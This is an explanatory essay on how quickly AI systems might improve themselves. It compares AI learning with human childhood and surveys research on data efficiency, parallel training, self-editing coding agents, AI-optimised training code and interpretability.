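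*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on the most recent completed round. In the 10-million-word track, the winner on standard language tasks learned by filling in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training. The improvement came from choosing these words better, using the same small amount of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for the 2026 round in English, Dutch and Chinese, which will test whether efficient methods work beyond English.

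Outside the competition, researchers have measured how far computing can replace data. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, but that the value of further repetition eventually fell to zero. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford University asked how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and no limit on computing. They repeated the text, used larger models, guarded much more strongly against memorisation, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that this combination would match their standard method with about a fifth of the data.

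A fivefold reduction is substantial, but small beside a 15,000-fold difference. This suggests that AI will need a different way of learning, not just more computing, to learn from as little experience as a child does. A self-improving AI might discover one, but the faster learning would then come from better design.

### Thousands of years of play

A machine needs much less recorded human experience if a computer can generate experience for it. To train AlphaZero at chess, DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate 44 million games of self-play in nine hours. After about four hours, the program was better than Stockfish, then a leading chess program. A person who played ten games a day for twenty years would play 73,000 games, about one six-hundredth as many. At the same rate per chip, one chip would have needed about five years to generate AlphaZero's games.

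OpenAI Five learned the team game Dota 2 in the same way. It played the equivalent of about 45,000 years over ten months, by OpenAI's count, and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. Cotra puts its training lower, at 200 lifetimes, and AlphaStar's at 10,000. By any of these estimates, the programs learned quickly in calendar time because they had far more experience than any human player.

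OpenAI gathered that experience by running many games in parallel, not by running one player at enormous speed. It ran the games at about half normal speed because this let it fit slightly more than twice as many onto the same machines. It then combined the lessons from all of them, which shows that a machine can pool parallel experience into one skill.

The two programs also learned unusually convenient subjects. A computer can simulate chess exactly, and every game ends with a clear result. Dota 2 is much more complicated, but it is still software. Even so, OpenAI Five could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

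OpenAI changed the program and the game's rules many times during the ten months. To avoid restarting training each time, it developed a technique it called surgery, which carried the trained network over to each new version. It later trained the final version from scratch in two months, and that copy won 98 per cent of its games against the original.

### How much can happen in parallel

Neural networks can pool experience because training works by repeated small corrections. Many copies of a network each process different examples. The computers average the resulting corrections, apply the average to every copy, and repeat. Byrnes notes that a brain-like method might not allow this. If one copy spent an hour learning to drive a truck while another learned to bake, nobody knows whether a single mind could hold both sets of memories without losing anything.

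Even with today's networks, adding more examples to each correction eventually stops helping. Suppose you ask people in the street which way the station is. Ten answers are more reliable than one, but ten thousand are hardly better than a hundred, and you still have to walk there. Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described the trade-off in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018):

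(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

A developer can reduce the number of corrections made in sequence by using more examples. If a task needs at least 10,000 corrections and at least 10 million examples, finishing in 20,000 corrections takes 20 million examples, and finishing in 11,000 takes 110 million. No number of examples will bring the corrections below 10,000.

Adding processors can shorten training a great deal at first, then less and less. Faster processors can still shorten each correction, but every correction also has to wait for a measurement of the machine's performance.

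How long it takes to tell whether a change has helped depends on what the machine is learning. Cotra calls the amount of experience needed the "effective horizon length" and considered values from one second to several years. A customer-service call might last a few minutes, but much of the skill lies in producing sensible sentences, so the machine can get useful feedback after every word. A machine learning to run a company may get no clear feedback for years.

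Making 10,000 corrections in sequence takes under three hours if each trial lasts a second, but 10,000 years if each lasts a year at human speed. Cotra expected that training on very long tasks would be practical only if the model could go through its experience thousands of times faster than a person, because it would otherwise take too much calendar time. A model can go through recorded or simulated experience that fast, but not live experience.

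### Learning after training

Unlike a human employee, a language model with frozen weights doesn't build lasting skill from a day's work, though it can use notes or the text in its input. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning. One difficulty is that new training tends to damage what a network has already learned.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes an attempt to train a model to teach itself. The model read a passage and wrote study notes, which the researchers used to update its weights. Its accuracy on questions about the passage, answered without the text, rose from 33 to 47 per cent. However, its memory of earlier passages got worse as it studied new ones, and testing each set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds. The experiment shows that models can learn from new material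 soon after reading it, but not yet that they can accumulate years of learning.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now leads Safe Superintelligence, considers this kind of learning the central problem. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that today's models generalise dramatically worse than people. A teenager, for example, can learn to drive with about ten hours of practice. He accepted that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, but people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and those skills are too recent for that. He took this as a sign that people have a better way of learning.

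Sutskever compared the system he hopes to build to a very able fifteen-year-old who is eager to learn but doesn't yet know much. It would enter the economy and learn jobs by doing them. Many copies could learn different jobs and then combine what they had learned. He forecast that a system that learns as well as a person would arrive in five to twenty years. On this view, a machine would still need a period of learning on the job, though thousands of copies might go through it at once.

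David Silver, who led the AlphaZero project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human data is running out as a source of progress. They think AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions, in continuous streams of experience that last for years. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more, with software checking every step.

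Silver and Sutton recognise that the same approach could slow AI down in fields that depend on physical trials. They suggest that this dependence may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

### Where the world sets the pace

A simple formula separates the part of learning that computing shortens from the part that it doesn't:

T = S(W + C/P)

T is the total time, S is the number of corrections that must happen in sequence, and W is the time each one waits for feedback from the world. C is the computation each correction needs, and P is the computing speed. The formula ignores delays between chips and assumes that each correction has to wait for the one before it.

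Suppose a machine needs 10,000 corrections, and each takes ten minutes of computation and an hour's wait for a physical test. Learning takes 486 days. Computers ten times as fast reduce that only to 424 days, and infinitely fast ones to 417. If a simulator with negligible running time replaces the physical test, learning takes 69 days on the original computers and 7 days on computers ten times as fast.

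| What the machine has to learn | Source of feedback | Effect of more computing |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | An exact simulation | Large, until corrections have to run in sequence |
| Knowledge that people have written down | The text itself | Large, until useful text runs short |
| Writing software | Automatic tests | Large if the tests are quick |
| Handling objects | A simulator, then a real robot | Large for the simulated part only |
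| Whether a drug is safe | Patients, over months or years | Small |
| Whether a training method works in a large model | A large training run | Large if more chips can share the run |

More computing can speed up a robot's practice in simulation, but not in the real world. In 2016, Google researchers used up to 14 robot arms to make 800,000 attempts at picking up objects over two months. More processors would not have made the arms move faster, though more arms would have helped. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand on about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The real hand could then make the turns needed to solve a Rubik's cube, but it succeeded only 20 per cent of the time from the hardest starting positions.

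Byrnes considers the possibility that a machine could reach general intelligence only by handling objects and talking to people for tens of thousands of hours in sequence. Even infinitely fast computers would not shorten those hours. He thinks this is very unlikely to be necessary, and expects books, videos and virtual worlds to provide most of the education, with a little physical practice at the end. Language models support his view about knowledge, but slow progress in robotics is a reason to be less confident about physical skill.

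In some fields, feedback is too poor for a faster learner to gain much. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that long-term political events offer forecasters practically no reliable patterns to learn. Even in weather forecasting, long-range accuracy depends on how many measurements forecasters have, and more thinking can't supply missing ones.

AI research is mostly at the favourable end of this range. Code runs in seconds and small experiments finish in minutes or hours, so a machine could learn much of a programmer's skill as fast as its owner can supply computing. Judging which ideas will still work in a model that takes months to train is a different skill, and a human researcher may see only a few dozen such results in a career. A machine could study the records of every run its company had ever made, but few of those would be of full-size models,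 and each new example would require another large training run.

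## Whether access to its own code speeds improvement

More computing can speed up learning within a given design. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to gain much more by improving its design, because it could read and rewrite its own code, which people can't do with their brains. However, much of what makes a modern AI system capable isn't code in the ordinary sense. Human engineers can also read and change the parts that are code, so a system might improve quickly for reasons mostly unrelated to editing itself.

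### What people can change about themselves

People can improve their minds, sometimes greatly, by learning facts, practising skills, forming habits and using tools such as writing. In an experiment published in 1980, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and William Chase trained a student, Steve Faloon, to repeat strings of digits after hearing them once. After more than 230 hours of practice over about a year and a half, he could repeat 79 digits instead of 7. Faloon, a keen runner, had learned to group the digits into running times. When the experimenters switched to letters, he could remember only about six. He had learned a much better way to use his memory, but its underlying capacity seems not to have increased.

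People can't inspect most of what happens in their brains, and they often misjudge why they do things. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a test in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers strongly preferred the rightmost pair. None gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered.

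People are even less able to edit their brains directly. Sleep, drugs and surgery all affect the brain, but nobody can find the connections behind a bad habit and change only those.

### Scaffold, training code and weights

An AI system has three layers that engineers, or the system itself, might change.

| Layer | What it contains | Rough human counterpart | Can an AI read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
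| Scaffold | Instructions, tools, memory and the program that connects them | Habits, notes and tools | Yes |
| Training code | The programs and data recipes that produce the weights | Schooling, and part of what genes do | Yes |
| Weights | Billions of numbers | Connections between neurons | Mostly not, though it can copy and measure them exactly |

A change to the scaffold takes effect as soon as the program restarts, while a change to the training code has no effect until after a training run. In principle, a change to the weights could take effect immediately, but somebody would have to know which numbers to change.

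Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have made some progress on that problem. In 2024 a team at Anthropic identified millions of "features", patterns of activity that often match a recognisable idea, in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. When the team amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. Other researchers have found and altered the weights that store a single fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in.

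In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced short chains of reasoning in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then for Austin. The method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for a prompt of a few dozen words, a person needed hours to work through the result.

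Being made of software doesn't by itself give a mind insight into how it works. The same team found that the model had little such insight. To add 36 and 59, it used one pathway to estimate the total and another to calculate the last digit exactly. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Like the shoppers, it gave a plausible explanation that did not match what had happened.

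### Rewriting the scaffold

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for any complex AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the best-known experiment in self-editing code, borrows Schmidhuber's idea but tests whether a change helps instead of requiring a proof.

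They started with a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and run software. The model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Each round then had four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working descendants.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads a record of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
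3. The parent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent takes a set of coding tests, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software. The original agent had solved 20 per cent. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, and the improvements were sensible changes a human engineer might have made, such as editing a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

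The run took about two weeks, produced a new agent every 4.2 hours on average, and cost about $22,000, mostly in fees for using the models. This is extremely fast compared with human development, but the system was changing the equivalent of habits and tools, while the underlying model did not change.

Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with one part removed or changed, including on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages.

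| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30% |
| Edits itself but keeps only the latest agent | 23% | 14% |

The third row is the most direct evidence on whether self-editing matters. In that version, the original agent rewrote the others but never benefited from the improvements. It still gained 19 percentage points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. In the full system, 51 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent when the original agent made every change, which suggests that better agents were also better at making agents.

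But the full system also cost more than twice as much to run. It gained about 1.4 points for every thousand dollars, while the version with a fixed editor gained 1.9, though its progress tapered off early. The last row further weakens the case for self-access, because how the researchers organised the search mattered more than whether the agent was editing itself. The version in that row could edit itself as freely as the full system, but it gained only three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. Without an archive, one bad change handicapped every later agent.

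All these scores probably overstate the method's performance slightly, because the system chose its best agents using the same tests. The winning agent scored 30.7 per cent on the full Polyglot benchmark, compared with 38 per cent on the 50-task sample. The advantage of self-editing seems fairly robust, since three full runs on the Polyglot sample averaged 40.7 per cent and varied little.

### Where scaffold gains level off

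How much a better scaffold helps depends on the model that uses it. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the scaffold developed on SWE-bench, it scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent in the original scaffold. But the scaffold developed on Polyglot, using a different model, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Polyglot score only from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent.

Later results show a similar pattern. In *Evo²* (2026), a single model with fixed weights performs coding tasks and rewrites its own scaffold. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the method solved 48.3 per cent of a 60-task sample from SWE-bench, while rival methods solved between 19.4 and 24.4 per cent. With Claude Haiku 4.5, which already did well in its original scaffold, the method solved 47.8 per cent and rival methods between 42.2 and 45.0 per cent. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because its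 score comes from the better of two final scaffolds, while each rival method had only one.

Further editing can also make an agent worse. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes an agent for digital avatars. An AI diagnosed the agent's failures and proposed changes to its scaffold, and a human developer decided which to keep. Accuracy rose from 82.4 to 92.1 per cent after the first revision and to 92.6 after the second. The third and fourth revisions added rules for rare cases and lowered either accuracy or effectiveness, so the developers went back to the second.

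These results support Ord's expectation that scaffold gains run out while the model stays the same. Some researchers hope to delay that point by letting the system change how it searches. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not do this, because it could not edit the program that chose parents and kept the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the successors covered in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), tries to choose parents by how well their descendants do, because an agent that scores well may still produce weak descendants.

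### Improving the training code

Changes to training code can affect the model itself. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system that improves programs whose results a computer can score. A person supplies a problem description, a working initial program, and a way to score alternatives. Google's Gemini models then propose changes, the system runs and scores each new program, and the best ones become starting points for the next changes.

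Google used AlphaEvolve on the code that trains Gemini. The system found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller ones, which made that part of the code 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. These figures imply that the multiplications had taken up about 5 per cent of the training time.

That saving hardly shortens a round of self-improvement, though it is worth a lot of money to Google. The time saved in engineering was much larger. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve cut this kind of optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing Google's AI chips. The system also took two days to find better rules for deciding what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had previously taken people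 months.

These are a company's accounts of its own successes, and they leave out much of the human work around the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that mathematicians and other specialists spent many months learning how to describe problems so that AlphaEvolve would produce valid solutions. If a search takes two days but people need months to define what counts as a good answer, faster searching won't shorten the project much.

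Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test with much larger gains. Anthropic gives each model it releases a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model edits the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

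The models improved at this task very quickly, but that doesn't mean Anthropic's training runs became 52 times as fast. The test program trains a small model and evidently left a lot of room for improvement. Google's engineers had presumably already tuned Gemini's training code, which would help explain why AlphaEvolve could save only 1 per cent. The human estimate is also based on only a few hours' work, and a researcher with several weeks might get well beyond 4 times.

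The rise from 3 to 52 came from giving the same test to successive Claude models, with Anthropic training better models in between, so it doesn't measure a program that kept improving itself. A person also chose the goal and how to measure success. The test is good evidence that AI can now do one part of training research faster than people when it can read the code and check its score within minutes or hours.

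### Changing the weights

None of these experiments improved a model by having it read its weights and write better ones. Zweiger and colleagues, who trained a model to write its own study notes, considered it infeasible to show a model its own weights. Even a small model with 7 billion weights would fill a million-token input 7,000 times if each weight took one token. In their method, SEAL, the ordinary training program adjusts the weights.

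In their main experiment, the model wrote five sets of notes for each of 50 passages. The researchers trained and tested three separate copies of the model on each set, then taught the model to write more like the notes that had worked best. Each round therefore required 750 short training runs, which took about six hours on two Nvidia H100 chips.

| What the model studied | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
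|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passages alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passages and its own notes, before SEAL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passages and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passages and its own notes, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

The figures are the model's accuracy on questions about the passages it could no longer see. Most of the gain came in two rounds, which took about twelve hours of computation. Further rounds added little, apparently because the model had settled on breaking each passage into short, simple facts.

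Comparing the smaller model's notes with those of GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, helps test whether self-access matters. With one passage at a time, GPT-4.1's notes were almost as useful as the smaller model's own. With 200 passages, the smaller model's own notes were clearly better. It may have learned to write notes that suited its own way of learning, but the advantage may also have come from training, because Zweiger and colleagues trained only the smaller model for the task. A fairer test would train GPT-4.1 to write notes for the smaller model.

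SEAL also gives the model much less freedom than a seed AI would have. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that a "self-edit" could in principle be any program that changes the system. In both studies, however, the model could choose only training data and a few settings.

Agents can now manage a larger part of the training process. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Amazon in which AI agents improved the post-training of a language model with 30 billion weights. Post-training covers the stages after a model's first long period of training. In each of four rounds, eight agents worked on copies of the same training code. One ran it unchanged for comparison, while the others edited the code and data, launched training runs, fixed errors and tested the results. Another agent then used their findings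 to rewrite the instructions for the next round.

The agents competed against people in a public contest on logical puzzles. Their score rose from 0.80 to 0.86, while the best human entry scored 0.87. They came eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries, with no human intervention between the system's setup and the final submission.

| Round | Score on the system's internal test | Score on the public leaderboard |
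|---|---|---|
| Starting code | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

By the third round, the agents were raising the internal score with changes that barely affected the public one, mainly by improving at one type of puzzle involving equations. The coordinating agent noticed the gap and asked for changes that might lower the internal score but improve the public one. This was a useful research judgement, but the agent needed an outside score to see the mistake. The agents also used the leaderboard to guide their search, so their final score somewhat overstates how good the model was.

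The four rounds took several weeks. Similar experiments on very small models can finish in five minutes, but here the agents waited hours or days for each result and could repeat only a few runs. Shi and colleagues first gave agents specialised jobs and let them build on one another's unfinished work. This approach failed because unnoticed differences accumulated until nobody could tell which changes had helped. In the version that worked, every round started from the original model and training code, and only the lessons carried over.

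The loop was less recursive than it sounds because the newly trained model did not help train its successor, and the coordinating agent couldn't change the basic rules that governed it. *EvoTrainer* (2026) extends the approach by letting agents revise the tools they use to diagnose training problems. Its agents beat a human-designed training recipe by 4.39 points on a software-engineering model with 9 billion weights. Both studies are good evidence that AI can improve the process that sets another model's weights without either AI having to understand those weights.

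### Whether the code has to be its own

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI doesn't need full access to itself to improve. The history of AI supports this view, since people have designed every AI system so far without being able to read their own brains. An AI that understood the subject as well as they do could likewise use general knowledge and experiments to design a successor without seeing its own code.

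The experiments also suggest that an outside designer can produce most of the gains. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed editor produced nearly two-thirds of the improvement. *EvoTest* (2025) used OpenAI's o3 to rewrite the scaffold of an agent that ran on a different model, Qwen3-32B, and this improved the agent more than methods that updated Qwen's weights. AlphaEvolve's changes speed up the training of future Gemini models but do not improve the models that propose them.

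All these designers could still read the program they were improving. An AI without access to its developer's training code would have to spend time writing its own, and it would need computing power and data to run it. A copy of the weights could save even more time, because the AI could continue training an existing model instead of spending months training a new one from the beginning. It wouldn't need to understand the weights to do this.

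A more basic objection is that Yudkowsky's original argument assumed a seed AI made largely of parts that programmers had designed and that the AI could learn to understand. A large neural network gets its abilities from training, which sets numbers called weights that nobody designed. The special sense for code that Yudkowsky described could help such a system with its scaffold and training program, but most of what it knows and can do is in the weights.

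Interpretability could weaken this objection. If an AI could find which of its weights cause a weakness and edit them directly, some improvements might take minutes instead of requiring a new training run. A researcher can already copy a network exactly, change one part, give both copies the same question, and restore the original if the change does harm, which nobody could do with a living brain. But today's methods explain too little of a large model for anyone to redesign it this way, and its developers can run the same experiments.

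How much access to its own code speeds an AI's improvement therefore depends on which humans it is compared with. A person trying to improve their own mind has nothing like a complete, editable copy of the program that organises their work. Faloon practised for about a year and a half to develop one new method of remembering digits, while the Darwin Gödel Machine tried a new scaffold every few hours. AI researchers, however, already have the scaffolds, training code and weights of the systems they develop. If AI improves those systems faster than the researchers can, this is probably because it writes and tests code more quickly and can run many experiments at once.

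## Whether freedom from biological growth removes the delay

People have to grow as well as learn, whereas a developer normally creates a neural network at full size in moments, with random weights, and then trains it. How much time this saves depends on why childhood is long. A machine avoids the delay if people mature slowly because tissue grows slowly, but only part of it if the reason is that competence takes many years of experience.

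### Why people grow slowly

Human babies are born with unusually undeveloped brains. According to *Take it to the limit*, a newborn's brain is 28 per cent of the size of its mother's, compared with an average of 43 per cent in other primates. The traditional explanation, called the "obstetrical dilemma", is that a wide birth canal makes childbirth safer, but a narrow pelvis is supposed to make upright walking more efficient, so babies have to be born while their heads still fit.

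Critics point out that small studies found no clear link between hip width and the energy cost of walking. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (Grunstra, Betti and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed data on 23 women and found a weak but statistically significant link. It also cites medical evidence that a wider birth canal raises the risk of pelvic floor disorders, which would favour a narrower one even if walking made no difference. A rival theory is that the mother's body can't supply enough energy for a longer pregnancy. Under either theory, most of the brain's growth has to happen after birth. A computer has no such limit, because its owner can install all its memory before training begins.

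As well as growing after birth, the brain forms far more synapses than it will keep, then prunes many of them, and experience helps determine which ones survive. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* puts peak synapse density at two to three years of age. Myelin continues to form around nerve fibres at a high rate until about age ten. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* estimates that this growth and refinement takes three to four months in mice but up to 20 or 25 years in people.

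Children also have sensitive periods, when they learn certain things, such as the sounds of a language, much more easily than they will later. These periods usually come early, so a person can't simply wait for the brain to finish growing before learning. A developer, by contrast, can save a copy of a network early in training and return to that state at any time.

### The energy cost of a child's brain

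The brain's demand for energy may explain why children's bodies stay small for so long. Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues measured that demand in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014), using existing PET and MRI scans. The PET scans showed how much glucose, the brain's main fuel, each gram of tissue used, and the MRI scans showed how large the brain was at each age. From these, the team calculated the brain's total glucose use from birth to adulthood and compared it with the body's energy needs and rate of weight gain.

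| Brain's share of the body's energy | At birth | At the childhood peak |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used at rest, males | 52.5% | 66.3% |
| Energy used at rest, females | 59.8% | 65.0% |
| Total daily energy, males | 35.4% | 43.3% |
| Total daily energy, females | 38.7% | 43.8% |

The brain's energy burden on the body peaked at four to five years old, when children gained weight most slowly. Scientists had expected the peak at birth, when the brain is largest relative to the body. As the brain's demand then fell, weight gain sped up in proportion until puberty. In Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014), the anthropologist Christopher Kuzawa concluded that "our bodies can't afford to grow faster" in early childhood.

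The peak depends more on the brain's activity than on its size. Kuzawa and Blair (2019), in *Is the Energy Demand of the Developing Brain Related to Lifetime Obesity*, explain that the outer layer of a newborn's brain uses about 30 per cent less glucose per gram than an adult's, but by early childhood it uses twice as much as an adult's. By then the brain has nearly finished growing, while its synapses are close to their greatest density. Much of the energy therefore goes to connections that the child is using and sorting through, so learning accounts for part of it.

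The PET data came from only 29 children and 7 adults. Doctors had scanned them for medical reasons, though the scans showed no obvious abnormality. In *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?*, Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues (2022) checked the timing by measuring blood flow to the brain instead. Among 42 children aged twelve or under, the flow peaked at 5.6 years, close to the earlier estimate of 5.2 years for glucose.

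The evidence that the brain's demand causes the slow growth is weaker. After allowing for age, Aronoff and colleagues found no sign that children with more blood flow to the brain had a lower body mass index. The sample was small, though, and body mass index doesn't measure growth rate. In *Skeletal muscle-induced hypoglycemia risk, not life history energy trade-off*, Skoyles (2014) objects that growing takes little energy. He suggests that children stay small because more muscle would put them at risk of low blood sugar.

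Even if Kuzawa and colleagues are right, their explanation covers only part of the human timetable, because the brain's demand for energy is already falling by age six or seven, more than a decade before adulthood.

### Growing or learning

The brain reaches roughly adult size at about age six, when most of a child's education is still ahead, so growth in brain size can't explain why people take years longer to become competent. Other kinds of brain growth might still contribute to the delay. *Population-specific brain charts reveal Chinese-Western differences in neurodevelopmental trajectories* puts the peak volume of white matter, which contains the brain's long-distance wiring, at age 31.

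Anthropologists have tried to separate growing from learning by studying how children gather food, because foraging was the main work of adults for most of human history. *Foraging complexity and the evolution of childhood* (Pretelli, Ringen and Lew-Levy, 2022) combined records of 714 children and adolescents from 28 societies. On average, a five-year-old brought back about 20 per cent as much as a 20-year-old, and a ten-year-old about half as much. Children became good at collecting fruit early, but their returns from hunting and digging up tubers were still rising at the end of adolescence.

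This pattern suggests that difficult skills take longer to learn, but hunting and digging also require strength, and older children are bigger. Pretelli and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data how much of the improvement came from learning and how much from growing.

Other studies provide evidence for both:

- **Growing.** Among the Hadza of Tanzania, children who had spent time away at boarding school did no worse in a foraging test. *When ontogeny recapitulates phylogeny* found that the age at which a primate species handles food with adult skill closely follows its adult brain size. Species with larger brains started later, but then did not progress more slowly.
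- **Learning.** *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?* cites research on the Tsimane of Bolivia, whose hunters killed the most game at 39, long after they had stopped growing.
- **Both at once.** *Development of foraging skills in two orangutan populations* suggests that young orangutans put their energy into learning first, and that their bodies catch up later.

*The Life History of Learning Subsistence Skills among Hadza and BaYaka Foragers* gives three reasons why subsistence skills take so long to learn. Children need enough strength and coordination before they can practise cracking mongongo nuts. They have to learn some tasks in order, such as climbing a tree before cutting honeycomb from it. The hardest tasks also require long experience. A machine can avoid the wait for strength, but it may still have to learn some things in order and need a great deal of experience.

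AI research requires no physical strength, and most people who do it reached their full height years earlier. The median age of new doctorate holders in computing is nearly 31. Some of that delay comes from the way universities and careers work, but the rest is mostly learning. Freedom from bodily growth would therefore probably save a smaller share of the time for AI research than for hunting.

Even if a machine needed every waking hour of a person's experience at a person's pace, it would finish sooner because it would have no body that needed sleep. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for about 13 of their first 20 years, so the machine could take in the same experience in about 13 years. To finish in three months, it would have to go through that experience about 50 times faster, learn from many experiences in parallel, or need less of it.

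### Childhood as a time to explore

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks learning is a large part of why childhood became so long. In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020), she points out that chimpanzees produce as much food as they eat by about age seven, while children in foraging societies can't support themselves until at least 15. Feeding children for so long is a heavy burden on adults, so she looks for a benefit that could outweigh it.

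Gopnik's explanation starts from a choice that any learner faces between using what they already know and exploring. A diner, for example, can return to a favourite restaurant or try a new one, which may be worse but will teach them something. Exploring is most useful at the beginning, when the learner knows little and has plenty of time to use what they discover. Gopnik argues that adults' care lets children spend years exploring before they have to make a living.

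Gopnik compares childhood to simulated annealing, a method computers use to search for good solutions. A hiker in fog who is looking for the highest peak and only ever walks uphill may end up on a small hill, with no way of knowing that a mountain stands nearby. Simulated annealing avoids this by making large, fairly random jumps at first and then smaller ones, so the search covers more ground before it settles. Gopnik thinks children's impulsiveness and curiosity have a similar effect.

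Other animals offer some support. Across many species, a longer period of immaturity tends to go with a larger brain and more learning. Chickens, for example, hatch with many of their skills in place and mature quickly. Cabbage white butterflies that rely more on learning take longer to develop and have fewer young.

That correlation doesn't show that learning caused the delay. Gopnik accepts that a large brain might take longer to develop, or that a long childhood might be a by-product of a long life. *Evidence for the Adaptive Learning Function of Work and Work-Themed Play* describes researchers who favour the second explanation. They argue that once adults began to live longer, evolution would have delayed maturity whether or not children had more to learn.

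If Gopnik is right, a machine still needs a lot of exploration, but that exploration doesn't necessarily take a long time. A child explores with one body and can't hand the results directly to another child. Gopnik notes that honeybees divide the work, with scouts exploring while other bees exploit what they find. Copies of a network can also explore in parallel and pool their results, as OpenAI Five did across its many games.

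Ordinary AI training is perhaps the clearest test of what happens without growth. The network usually has all its artificial neurons and connections from the start, yet training a leading model still takes about three months, all of it spent on learning and the computation that learning requires. Removing growth therefore doesn't remove the delay, though three months is far shorter than a childhood.

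### One training run, many copies

Once an AI has learned something, copying it saves time because the copies don't have to learn it again. A school can teach thousands of people at once, but each of them still has to do the learning.

Suppose a three-month training run produces a system as capable as a 20-year-old, and its developer wants 10,000 such systems. The table compares this with educating 10,000 people at the same time for 20 years.

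| | 10,000 people | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first one | 20 years | 3 months |
| Wait for all of them | 20 years | 3 months and a few hours |
| Total time spent learning | 200,000 years | 3 months |
| Learning time per worker | 20 years | 13 minutes |
| Wait for 10,000 more | 20 years | Hours, if enough chips are available |

The "few hours" is the time needed to send the weights to other machines. If the weights take up one terabyte, a connection of ten gigabits a second can transfer them in about 13 minutes. Each machine that receives a copy can then pass it on, so the number of copies doubles every 13 minutes. Fourteen rounds produce more than 10,000 copies in about three hours.

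In total, the people spend 800,000 times as long learning as the machine does. That figure is an 80-fold advantage in speed multiplied by a 10,000-fold advantage from copying. Only the speed advantage affects how soon one capable mind exists, and the example assumes that three months of training is enough to produce one.

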